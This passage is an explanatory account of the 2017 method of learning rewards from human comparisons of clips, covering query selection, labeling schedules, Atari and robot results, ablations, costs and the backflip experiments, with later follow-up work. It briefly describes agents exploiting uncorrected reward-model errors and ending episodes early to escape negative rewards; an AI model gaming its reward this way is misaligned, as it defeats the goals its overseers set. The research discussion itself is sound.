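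The critic is a weak point in this argument, because when the reward model changes, the critic's values are out of date until it learns the new ones. With a steady reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the critic supplies about 95% of the expected return in A2C's estimate, and the five actual rewards supply the rest. Part of the error cancels, because the formula adds the critic's value for one position and subtracts its value for another.

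A changing reward also affected exploration, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, the only algorithm setting they changed. TRPO normally relies on its small steps to keep the policy exploring for long enough. But a policy that has lost most of its randomness under an early reward model may never try the behavior that a later one would score highly. The researchers set the bonus to 0.01 on every robot task except Swimmer, where it was 0.001.

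### Choosing which pairs to show

The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it would show to people. The conference version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* adds that the clips came from the agent's latest behavior. Each of the three reward models in the ensemble predicted which clip a person would prefer, and the program kept the pairs with the highest variance among the predictions. The table gives three invented examples.

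| Predicted probability that clip 1 wins | Variance | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.002 | Low |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | Lowest |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | High |

In the second row, all three models give each clip an even chance of being preferred. The two clips may be equally good, so another answer would add little. In the third row the models disagree, so a clear answer could improve at least two of them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) says the system asks about the pairs where it is most uncertain which clip is better. That is slightly misleading, because the average prediction is equally uncertain in both rows, at 0.5.

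Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation, and it made results worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour and colleagues had done with their much smaller models.

However the program ranks the pairs, it can only choose among things the policy has done. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) explain how this can leave an error in the reward model uncorrected. Suppose that halfway through training the policy happens on an unfamiliar situation that is very good. The reward model has not been trained on anything like it, so its score is more or less random and probably lower than the score for some familiar, fairly good situation. The policy then learns to avoid the new situation, so no clips of it reach the person who could have corrected the mistake.

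One of their test problems requires ten correct choices in a row between two actions, and any mistake leads to a dead end. Random behavior succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. The 2017 method did worse on it than methods that could copy an expert's demonstrations. Three changes to the method each improved the result:

- training the policy more slowly, so that it stayed random for longer;
- taking a random action 10% of the time while recording clips;
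- giving the agent a bonus for situations that rarely appeared in comparisons.

The random actions gave the most stable results across all the test problems, while the bonus did poorly on two of them, perhaps because it caused too much exploration. Freire and colleagues' results support the decision to retune the entropy bonus, but they don't show how often the trap occurred in the 2017 experiments, because the tests used toy problems, synthetic labels and a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

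### When to ask for comparisons

At the start there was no trained policy, so the first clips showed random behavior. Comparisons of these early clips made up 175 of the 700 total (25%) on the robot tasks, and there were 500 of them on Atari.

After that, the rate of new comparisons fell as training went on. On Atari it was roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of frames of training so far. The table works this out for a run with 5,500 comparisons, assuming that the total includes the first 500 and that the 50 million time steps of training are the frames in the formula.

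| T | Rate relative to the start | New comparisons per million frames | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 417 | 500 |
| 5 million | 0.5 | 209 | 1,945 |
| 50 million | 0.09 | 38 | 5,500 |

More than a third of the comparisons thus come in the first tenth of training. The actual numbers differed somewhat because Christiano and colleagues lowered the rate in stages, every 5 million frames. For the robots, they replaced the 5 million in the formula with 2 million, so the rate halved after 2 million frames.

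The schedule is a compromise between collecting comparisons early and collecting them later. The policy needs a reasonable reward from the beginning, but it later reaches situations that the early comparisons did not cover. If the comparisons stop too soon, the agent may exploit uncorrected errors in the reward model.

The researchers could follow the schedule only approximately with human labelers, because contractors gave feedback at uneven rates. They attribute the Hopper robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule. They also suspect that uneven labeling hurt the Atari results by concentrating the comparisons on narrow parts of the game.

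On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes over its first comparisons before they began training the policy. They wanted to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model. A bad start can be permanent because a policy that has stopped exploring may not produce the clips needed to correct the reward.

During the rest of an Atari run, the reward model typically trained on one comparison for every ten time steps of play. Over 50 million steps, that comes to 5 million training examples drawn from a few thousand human answers, so the model trained on each answer hundreds of times or more. This helps explain why the researchers took so many precautions against memorization.

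The reward model trained on only the last 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight once the total became large. On the schedule in the table, the system would start dropping old comparisons after about 12 million frames, and the original 500 would all be gone by about 16 million. From then on, the reward model would train only on behavior from partly trained policies and could gradually become less accurate on random play. This matters little unless the policy returns to such behavior, in which case new clips would show it.

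### Removing hints from the environment

Christiano and colleagues wanted to test whether people's comparisons alone could teach an agent the task, so they removed features of the environment that would give the task away. They covered the Atari scores and no longer ended an episode, which is one run of the task, when the agent fell or lost a game. They also dropped the torque penalties, but for a different reason.

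The penalty for falling was part of the true reward, which the agent did not receive, so it had to learn the penalty from comparisons. The Atari program still restarted finished games but gave the agent no signal that a game had ended, so all the games formed one continuous episode. Except in Pong, where each lost point already lowers the score, the synthetic labels included a penalty for the end of a game.

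The appendix also lists "life loss ending an episode" among the standard Atari settings. This presumably applies only to the comparison agents trained on the real score, because it would otherwise contradict the rest of the description.

Comparisons don't determine the reward's offset, so the end of an episode can matter a great deal. Suppose a run ends when the robot falls, and the reward model scores a hopping step 0.2 higher than a stumbling step. The two lines below, which ignore discounting, differ only in the offset and predict the same answer to every comparison of equally long clips.

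| Offset | 20 stumbling steps, then a fall | 1,000 hopping steps | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 20 × 1.0 = 20 | 1,000 × 1.2 = 1,200 | Hopping |
| −1 | 20 × (−1.0) = −20 | 1,000 × (−0.8) = −800 | Falling |

With a negative offset, the agent does best by falling as soon as possible, since falling ends the run and stops the negative rewards. Shifting the average reward to zero wouldn't fully solve this, because an agent stuck in below-average play would still lose reward at every step and could gain by ending the run.

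Imitation learning has the same problem. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) attributes it to the zero reward that methods such as GAIL implicitly give after an episode ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the effect of always-positive rewards survival bias and the effect of always-negative rewards termination bias. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL on two tiny tasks in which the agent could end the episode at any time. Every step earned 1 point in one task and lost 1 point in the other. Two implementations matched an expert on the first task and did worse than random behavior on the second. The third ended episodes early, so it succeeded on the second task and failed on the first.

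Such a bias can also make a method look better than it is. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library that includes the 2017 method, an agent can solve some common tasks by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. In CartPole, for example, the episode ends when a pole falls over, so any constant positive reward teaches the agent to keep it upright. The documentation also cites an experiment in which GAIL reached a third of an expert's performance without any demonstrations.

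By default, the library blocks training with the 2017 method on tasks whose episodes vary in length. Users can override this. According to the documentation, doing so may be reasonable when the ending reveals little about the task, for example when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls over.

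## June 2017: results on robot tasks and Atari games

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports experiments on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. On each, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on three kinds of reward: one learned from people's comparisons, one learned from synthetic labels, and the task's true reward. They aimed to come close to the results of training on the true reward without letting the agent see that reward, and did not expect to beat them.

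The program that supplied the synthetic labels always picked the clip with more true reward, so these runs show what the method can do with perfect answers. Any shortfall compared with training on the true reward comes from learning from comparisons. Any further difference in the runs with human answers comes from the people, their instructions or chance. In some Atari games, both clips in a pair often contained no points, and the program labeled such pairs as ties. Ties never made up a large majority of the data.

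| | Robot tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by people | 700 | 5,500 |
| Synthetic labels | 350, 700 or 1,400 | 3,300 or 5,500 |
| Runs per task, synthetic labels or true reward | 5 | 3 |
| Runs per task, comparisons by people | 1 | 1 |

The paper's text also gives 350, 700 and 1,400 as the numbers of synthetic labels for Atari. This is apparently a mistake, because the text later discusses Atari runs with 3,300 labels.

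### Instructions for the labelers

The contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. At three to five seconds per answer, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour.

For the robots, the instructions said which clip to prefer and often how to break a tie:

| Task | Better behavior | If the clips are about equal |
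|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker | The robot's center moves to the right | The higher center wins |
| Swimmer, Cheetah | The robot moves to the right as fast as possible | |
| Ant | The robot stands upright or, failing that, has its center as high as possible | The faster movement to the right wins |
| Reacher | The tip of a robot arm stays close to a red dot | |
| Pendulum | The pendulum points up | |
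| Double pendulum | Both pendulums point up and the cart stays near the center of its track | |

For Atari, contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, because short clips make little sense to someone who has never seen the game. The guide to what they should look for in the agent's play was about a line long for each game. For BeamRider, a space shooter, it was "shoot enemy ships (good), and don't get shot (very bad)", and for the racing game Enduro it was "pass as many cars as you can, and don't get passed by cars".

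These instructions go beyond describing the true reward. On Ant, a contractor who follows them must prefer a robot that is standing still to one that has fallen over and is sliding to the right. The researchers had decided in advance that balance mattered more than speed, and the agent learned this priority from the human labels.

### Robot tasks: close to the true reward with 700 comparisons

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the average performance of agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, but their learning was less stable and their results varied more. The tasks differed in difficulty, and Christiano and colleagues included the pendulum for comparison because it is about as complex as the problems in earlier work on learning from preferences.

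Human answers were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, 700 human answers did about as much as 350 to 700 synthetic answers.

The exception was Ant, where human labels clearly beat synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction about standing upright, an idea that came from the researchers rather than the contractors and worked as reward shaping. A robot that can stay on its feet is better placed to learn to walk, and the human labels rewarded staying upright even when the robot was going nowhere. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, set by a programmer, but it was less useful than the instruction.

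### How a learned reward could beat the true one

Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, even though the labels contain no information beyond the true reward and omit most of it. One of the paper's conference reviewers called the result "highly unexpected", found the paper's explanation unsatisfying, and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

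That explanation also involves reward shaping, but here the shaping is accidental. Each comparison covers a whole clip, so the reward model assigns some reward to everything that tends to occur in good clips. If a robot usually bends its leg just before a long hop, bending the leg may earn a positive reward. The agent then gets its reward earlier, which makes it easier to work out which action earned it.

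The conference version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* adds subtle changes in the relative scale of the rewards and the entropy bonus as two less interesting possible explanations. Both are plausible. The researchers had raised the bonus to help agents cope with a changing reward, and extra exploration can help with a fixed reward too. A fair test would train agents on the true reward with the same bonus and scaling, but the paper reports no such test. There is good evidence that learning from comparisons reduced performance little on these tasks, but the result only weakly supports the claim that a learned reward is better than a programmed one.

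Another reviewer suspected that people judge a clip by something closer to its value, meaning the reward they expect to follow, and that their answers therefore shape the reward. This could help explain the results with human labels, but not those with synthetic labels, which came from a program that only added up the rewards within each clip.

### Atari games: from near-perfect Pong to failure on Q*bert

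The Atari results were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward, even with only 3,300 labels. On Seaquest and Q*bert, they learned more slowly but eventually came close to that performance. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they never matched it, though they improved a lot and often passed the first level of Space Invaders.

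The 2017 paper plots the scores as curves. In their 2018 follow-up, Ibarz and colleagues give approximate numbers for six of the games, next to the scores of their own agents, which learned from comparisons using a different reinforcement learning algorithm, DQN. The last column below shows the average score of the expert game tester who recorded demonstrations for the follow-up.

| Game | 2017 agents, 3,300 labels | 2017 agents, 5,500 labels | DQN agents, 3,400 labels | DQN agents, 6,800 labels | Expert player |
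|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 38 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 641 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 | −8 |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 | 74,374 |

The 2017 columns almost certainly show agents trained on synthetic labels. Only those agents had runs with 3,300 labels, and a score of 0 on Enduro would contradict what the paper says about human labels. The figures are also rough. The table lists a score of 20 for Breakout with 5,500 labels, while the 2017 paper mentions a score of 50 "with enough labels".

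A Pong game ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so 20 is nearly perfect. In Seaquest, the 2017 agents came near the level of ordinary training but scored only about 1,200, while the expert scored more than 74,000. Ibarz and colleagues found that their own agents never learned to bring the submarine up for air. They attribute this to the removal of the signal that a game has ended. The agent loses a little reward when its submarine runs out of air, but it gains more by using the extra time to shoot. They also found that comparisons did not convey how much more rescuing all the divers is worth than shooting enemies.

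The DQN agents did worse on BeamRider and Q*bert with 6,800 labels than with 3,400. Some of this difference may be chance, since there were only three runs per setting.

### People against the program on Atari

On most games, 5,500 human comparisons worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and labels arrived at an uneven rate.

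Mistakes alone probably don't explain it. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates of 5% to 10% in experiments with contractors, and adding errors to synthetic labels at those rates reduced performance only slightly in most games. Robot tasks may be more sensitive. In *B-Pref* (2021), Lee, Smith and colleagues built simulated teachers with different human weaknesses and used them to test two methods on walking and object-handling tasks. One was the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. Both methods worked fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with a teacher that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

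The agent did worst on Q*bert, where it never learned to beat the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. Follow-up experiments by Ibarz and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. A reward model trained on human comparisons failed to capture fine distinctions within a 25-step clip, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two, while a model trained on synthetic labels captured them. Over 1,000 steps both models tracked the score well, and Ibarz and colleagues concluded that the missing detail did not matter much. However, their agents had also seen expert demonstrations, which helped a great deal on this game.

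On Enduro, human labels worked much better than synthetic ones. An agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it has little to learn from, whether it trains on the score or on synthetic labels. The contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, and the agent they trained beat the one trained on the true score. People had also rewarded the steps before success on Ant, but the Enduro instructions only mentioned passing cars, so this shaping seems to have come from the contractors themselves.

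Synthetic labels can teach an agent to play Enduro. The DQN agents in the table learned from 3,400 synthetic labels and scored 1,400, more than twice the expert's score. Synthetic labels worked poorly in 2017 because the experiments combined them with a reinforcement learning algorithm that explored this game badly. Christiano and colleagues make the same point when they call their human-trained agent's results comparable to those of DQN. Human shaping made up for the weak exploration, and a different algorithm could do the same.

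Human shaping doesn't always help, either. In the follow-up, human labels beat synthetic ones only on BeamRider and were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The 2017 instructions for Breakout may have encouraged the same preference, since they list "hit the ball with the paddle" first in describing good play.

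The two laboratories described the Atari results differently. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that in a couple of games, such as Q*bert and Breakout, the system "failed to work at all". OpenAI reported "strong and sometimes superhuman performance" in many of the environments. The paper describes substantial improvement on Breakout with synthetic labels. DeepMind's verdict makes sense if it refers to the runs with human labels, but it would be too harsh for the synthetic-label runs, where the agent scored 20 and an expert averaged 38. Compared with the expert scores in the table, "superhuman" is fair for Pong and Enduro, and for Breakout if the best reported score of 50 counts, but not for BeamRider, Q*bert or Seaquest.

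### One run for each human result

Each result with human labels comes from a single run. A second run would have needed a new set of comparisons, because the comparisons people are asked to make depend on what the agent does. This is a serious limit because reinforcement learning results can vary widely between runs. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes rebuilding the 2017 system. After Rahtz had come to believe that everything basically worked, three new copies of a successful run on the simplest task, moving a dot to the center of a square, produced one success and two failures.

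The Ant and Enduro results, where human labels worked better than synthetic ones, therefore come from one run each. Luck probably doesn't explain the Enduro result, because the agents trained on synthetic labels scored about 0. Small differences between human and synthetic labels on other tasks may be due to chance. The comparisons between synthetic labels and the true reward are more reliable because they use three to five runs, though that is still few.

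Most of the labelers were contractors, but one of the researchers labeled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. This weakens the evidence that non-experts can teach these two tasks. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues use the study as an example of how much labelers' expertise can differ, and add that researchers labeling data for their own model may be better motivated than paid workers. They also cite the contractor who did not follow the usual schedule and disrupted the Hopper run. Synthetic labels avoid such accidents, along with fatigue, distraction and disagreement between people. They are therefore convenient for research but a poor guide to how a method will work in practice, where there is no true reward to generate them from.

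### How much of the play people saw

Published figures differ on the share of the agent's behavior that people reviewed. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* says "less than 1%", which fits the 0.55% for an Atari run with 5,500 comparisons. Its abstract on the conference website and DeepMind's announcement both say about 0.1%. In a run of the same length, that would be 1,000 comparisons, fewer than any Atari agent in the main experiments received. Ibarz and colleagues also say less than 1%, for 6,800 comparisons covering at most 340,000 steps.

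The paper also says that a separate reward model cuts the amount of interaction with people by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or a factor of 1,000. On Atari, the factor is about 180 when measured in steps that people saw and about 9,000 when measured in answers, because people gave one answer for every 9,000 steps.

At 15 steps per second, 50 million steps amount to about 930 hours of play. The clips the contractors compared would last only about two and a half hours if each pair played once, side by side.

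### What a run cost

Christiano and colleagues estimate that an Atari run costs about $25 for computing and $36 for labeling. The computing estimate covers a day's rent for a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, at about $700 a month. The labeling estimate covers five hours of work at the US minimum wage, for about 5,000 labels.

The labeling estimate assumes 3.6 seconds per answer, near the fast end of the reported range. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour when they calculated human effort. At that rate, 5,500 labels take a little over seven hours and cost about $53. Neither figure covers writing instructions, organizing contractors or playing the games beforehand.

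Christiano and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already costs about as much as labeling. By their figures, halving the number of labels would save $18 out of $61. This argument holds for minimum-wage work on video games, but labeling would again make up most of the cost if only an expensive expert could judge the behavior.

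The estimate also covers only one successful run. Rahtz's reproduction took about eight months as a side project and cost about $850 in computing. Debugging took far longer than writing the code, and one error in scaling the rewards and images took a couple of months to find.

### Six changes to the method

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to find out how much that part matters. Christiano and colleagues ran six ablations, using 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari, with small exceptions.

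| Change | What the system did instead | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Showed random pairs of clips, not those with the most disagreement | Better than the original method on some tasks |
| No ensemble | Trained one reward model and chose pairs at random | Curves only |
| No online queries | Collected all comparisons at the beginning of training | Poor |
| No regularization | Dropped the penalty on large weights and kept only dropout | Curves only |
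| No segments | Compared single time steps (robots only) | Much worse for the same number of labels |
| Target | Learned from each clip's exact total reward | Worse on robots, mixed on Atari |

The paper notes that both the ensemble and regularization helped in early experiments, but does not discuss them further. Removing the ensemble also forces the system to choose pairs at random, so the benefit of averaging three models is the difference between the "random queries" and "no ensemble" results.

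When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and in Pong this sometimes led to endless rallies. None of the six experiments tested the schedule that collected fewer comparisons as training went on. Lee and colleagues later compared decreasing, constant and increasing schedules with the same total number of labels, and found no large differences on most tasks.

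### Comparisons or scores

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips mainly because they found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks. The ablation tests whether a reward model learns more from comparisons or from scores when both are perfect. It can't test the difference in human consistency, because a program supplied the answers and is equally consistent either way.

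On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores, even though a score gives a clip's exact total and a comparison shows only which of two clips is better. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varies a lot, which makes exact totals hard to predict. Suppose one clip is worth 100 and another is worth 2, and the model predicts 90 and 1. Training on scores minimizes the squared error, which is 100 for the first clip and 1 for the second. It will therefore mostly correct the first prediction, even though that one is already within 10% of the right value and the second is off by half. Training on comparisons only requires the model to rate the first clip clearly higher, which it already does.

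Differences in reward size caused little difficulty on Atari, because the researchers had limited each reward to between −1 and 1. The reward model then mainly had to predict whether the agent was gaining or losing. Limiting rewards this way would not have worked for the robot tasks, where the relative size of rewards matters for learning. On individual Atari games, comparisons and scores gave quite different results, but neither was better overall.

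The ablation supports using comparisons to avoid the problem of badly scaled rewards. The researchers based their claim that people find comparisons easier on their experience with labeling, and they reported no measurements of it.

### Clips or single frames

Replacing clips with single frames made the robot results much worse. Christiano and colleagues would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same performance from single frames. They did not run this test on Atari, where the reward model always takes four consecutive frames as input.

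Longer clips were more helpful per answer but less helpful per frame. This would be expected if an answer about a 60-step clip carries more information than an answer about one step, but less than 60 times as much. The best length depends on how long people take to judge the clips. People need a while to understand even a very short clip, so they give less information for nearly the same work as with a longer one. On Atari, longer clips were often easier to judge because they showed more of what was happening.

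A recent experiment found a smaller effect in the same direction. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained a simulated cheetah to satisfy two programmed teachers with different priorities, each of which answered 300 questions. They compared clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps. Agents trained with the shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, while those trained with 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. Since the teachers were programs, longer clips could not have made the questions easier to understand. The benefit must have come from what the reward model learned, presumably because each answer covered more behavior. Human labelers would also benefit from the extra context.

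### Does disagreement pick better questions?

In the 2017 ablations, showing people the pairs on which the three reward models' predictions differed most gave worse results on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from this method on Atari in 2018.

Later results on simulated robots were more favorable. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing pairs on Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, with ten runs for each. Choosing the pairs with the most disagreement among reward models beat random choice, as did choosing the pairs on which a single reward model was least certain. Choosing clips to cover the widest range of behavior did not help. The uncertain pairs led to more ties, but the agents still did better. On the cheetah task, Adikari and colleagues picked the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates, the same ratio as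 in 2017. The gain was consistent but small, and clip length mattered more.

Labels can also be collected in a different order. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) describes a test on clips from a fixed dataset. The reward models first learned from 20 random pairs, and their disagreement then guided the choice of the remaining pairs, up to 100 labels. This worked better than random choice but required several rounds of training.

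The method has done less well with language models. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports no significant improvement from an ensemble when the labels came from real people. A further test used artificial data in which the amount of randomness in the answers was known exactly. Disagreement within the ensemble was only weakly related to the reward model's errors, although larger ensembles did somewhat better.

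This suggests a reason for the mixed record. Disagreement is useful for choosing questions only if the models' predictions differ where they are wrong. Models with the same design and mostly the same data can make the same mistake, in which case their predictions match and the method has no basis for choosing that question. Three models, the number used in 2017, give a crude estimate at best. The problem may be smaller for robots, whose reward models take a short list of positions and speeds as input, than for models that take screen images or text. But the 2017 method also had trouble on some tasks for reasons nobody has established. Random choice needs no ensemble and no extra computing, and Adikari and colleagues kept it as their default.

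## June 2017: the backflip and other behaviors without a score

The benchmark tasks already had a reward, so in practice nobody would need human comparisons for them. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues write that the ultimate purpose of human feedback is to solve tasks that have no reward. They report teaching the Hopper to do backflips, the Half-Cheetah to run on one leg, and a car in the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars.

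These behaviors have no true reward, so there is no score to plot. The researchers started with a goal in plain words, judged how well clips met it, and published videos of the trained agents.

### What the three behaviors took

The researchers kept the settings from the benchmark experiments and did the labeling themselves.

| Behavior | Comparisons | Human time | Agent's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
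| Hopper does backflips | 900 | Under an hour | About 70 hours |
| Half-Cheetah moves forward on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | Not reported |
| Enduro car stays level with other cars | About 1,300 | Not reported | 4 million frames |

The Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so 900 comparisons covered at most 45 minutes of behavior. That is about 1% of the 70 simulated hours, which ran much faster than real time. For Enduro, 1,300 pairs of 25-step clips contain 65,000 steps, or 1.6% of the total if a frame is one time step. Both shares are slightly above the "less than 1%" in the paper's abstract, probably because these runs were short. The Enduro run was about a twelfth as long as a benchmark run.

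OpenAI said the backflip needed about 900 bits of feedback. This figure is best read as an upper limit, because a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and less if the answer is predictable.

The Enduro trial is the clearest test of whether the comparisons set the goal. The benchmark instructions for the same game were to pass as many cars as possible. The instructions for "even mode" were to mark down both passing and being passed, though an empty road was fine. With the new labels, the agent stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for much of the episode.

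The agent also got confused when the background changed. Christiano and colleagues don't explain why, but the policy and the reward model both worked from screen images. A new background changes much of the image even when the cars are in the same places, and a few million frames may not have been enough for the networks to learn to ignore the difference.

### A backflip reward written by hand

According to the 2017 paper, it is unclear how to write a reward by hand that would produce these behaviors. Yet OpenAI published one for the backflip in a footnote to its announcement. In mathematical form it is

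reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × power + 0.05 × backslide)

| Term | What it measures | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| backroll | How fast the torso rotates backward | Multiplies everything else, so an agent that doesn't rotate earns nothing |
| height | How high the torso is | Makes rotation in the air worth more than rotation near the ground |
| power (`vel_act` in the code) | Each joint's torque times its speed of rotation, added up | Favors pushing hard in the direction the joints are already moving |
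| backslide | How fast the robot travels backward | Adds a little for moving in the direction of the flip |

If the torso rotates backward at 5 radians per second at a height of 1.2 meters, with a power of 2 and a backward speed of 1, the bracket is 1 + 0.36 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.61 and the reward for that step is 8.05. A robot that rolls just as fast at a height of 0.5 meters without pushing or traveling still earns 5.75, so most of the reward comes from the rotation itself. Added up over a run, the backroll term measures the total angle turned, so every full backward turn adds the same amount to it, however the turn looks.

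The reward function has no term for landing. To keep flipping, the robot has to get its foot under it well enough to jump again, but a clean landing earns no extra reward. A person comparing two clips can take the landing into account without defining it.

OpenAI's researchers took two hours to write this function. They judged the resulting flip to be "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from comparisons, which had taken less than an hour of labeling. This supports the claim that someone who knows the method can quickly get a good backflip from it. It is weak evidence for anything broader, because the people who judged the elegance had also built the method, and they showed one example of each flip. They don't report how many flips succeeded, although they could easily have counted, or how many runs they tried. The labeling time also leaves out the work of building a system for collecting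 comparisons.

The researchers gave the labels themselves, which also matters because early in training no clip contains a backflip, so the labeler has to decide which failure is more promising. Someone who knows how the reward model learns might favor a clumsy lean backward because it could lead to a flip later, while a contractor might press "tie". The evidence that non-experts can use the method comes from the benchmark tasks.

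Writing such rewards has since become much easier. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a one-sentence goal and a description of the robot in code, and it wrote a reward function for a Hopper backflip. They trained a policy on it, watched 100 runs and agreed that all of them succeeded. A front flip succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. GPT-4 may have seen OpenAI's published reward function during training, and a successful flip isn't necessarily elegant, but the result is strong evidence that a reward function for a backflip can be written.

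People's judgments were still useful when the task description was ambiguous. When Xie and colleagues asked for an Ant that lies down, the first policy put it the wrong way up. A person watched the video and explained the mistake in a sentence, and GPT-4 corrected the reward.

### Could others repeat it?

In August 2017 OpenAI released RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the system. It contained a reward model, example agents and a web page for comparing clips. Excluding the agents, it was less than 1,000 lines of Python. The documentation of *rl-teacher* shows the Hopper backflip again, along with a tap-dancing Cheetah and a Walker that does ballet. Max Harms, who wrote much of the code, trained the ballet dancer. These tricks suggest that the backflip was not a lucky choice of task. But the documentation includes the warning that "all videos are cherry-picked", and it credits the design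 to Christiano and Amodei, so the tricks aren't independent confirmation.

Harms also extended the system to Atari and changed how it collects judgments. The extension keeps the clips in a sorted tree, so ranking them takes fewer comparisons. Placing a new clip among 1,000 sorted ones takes only about ten comparisons, since each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining positions.

Matthew Rahtz's reproduction was more independent. According to *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, it took eight months instead of the planned three.

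Two of Rahtz's bugs did not show up in the reward model's accuracy. One was the error in scaling the rewards and images. The other was that dropout switched off different parts of the network for the two clips in a pair, so the network processed them differently. Correcting this mistake broke training completely, but the accuracy looked the same. Apparently, a reward model can predict people's choices just as well and still be a worse reward to train on.

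Rahtz did eventually teach an agent to drive alongside other cars in Enduro using human comparisons. It took about two and a half hours:

- an hour to compare 500 pairs of clips of random driving;
- half an hour to train the reward model on the answers;
- an hour to train the policy while answering more questions.

This version had a single reward model, chose clips at random and asked for comparisons at a constant rate, so the behavior doesn't depend on the more elaborate parts of the 2017 system. A time limit ended each game before the weather changed, which avoided the background problem but didn't solve it. Rahtz noticed that the comparisons covered nearly every position a car could take on the track, so the network may have memorized good positions instead of learning a general idea of keeping level.

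### From 900 comparisons to 50

Four years after the first backflip, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (*PEBBLE*, 2021) taught a Hopper to do one with 50 comparisons. They also taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200 comparisons. The researchers again did the labeling themselves. Each clip lasted one second, and each behavior took at most an hour of human time.

Part of the saving comes from what the agent does before anyone compares anything. The first clips in 2017 showed random movement, which is hard to judge and says little about the goal. PEBBLE's agent first trains without human feedback, on a reward for reaching unfamiliar positions:

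reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest position visited so far)

The reward is high when the agent is far from anything it has done before, so it learns to move in many different ways. This makes the first clips a person sees more varied and coherent.

PEBBLE's other change is to reuse experience, which TRPO and A2C discard. It stores the agent's behavior, learns from it repeatedly and recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 synthetic labels, recalculating the rewards improved results a lot, and the initial exploration improved them further.

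Neither the 2017 paper nor PEBBLE counts successful flips, so their results don't show whether a backflip trained with 50 comparisons is as good as one trained with 900. However, Lee and colleagues provide better evidence of control than a single video, because they trained the same robot to wave different legs and to spin in opposite directions. A robot might wave a leg by chance, but it is unlikely to keep matching what the labeler wanted that way.

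They also used 200 comparisons to retrain a Walker that walked on one leg while getting the maximum score on its usual hand-written reward. After retraining, it used both legs. Running on one leg had been the goal for the Half-Cheetah in 2017 but was a defect here, a difference that a reward for forward speed doesn't capture.

Another way to save effort is to get several comparisons from one judgment. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a chart that sorts clips into groups of similar behavior. The user picks two groups and says which is better, and the program converts the answer into as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group. With 1,032 pairs, collected in 34 minutes, they taught the Hopper a double backflip. With about 600 pairs each, they taught the Walker to do the splits and the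 Half-Cheetah to stand up.

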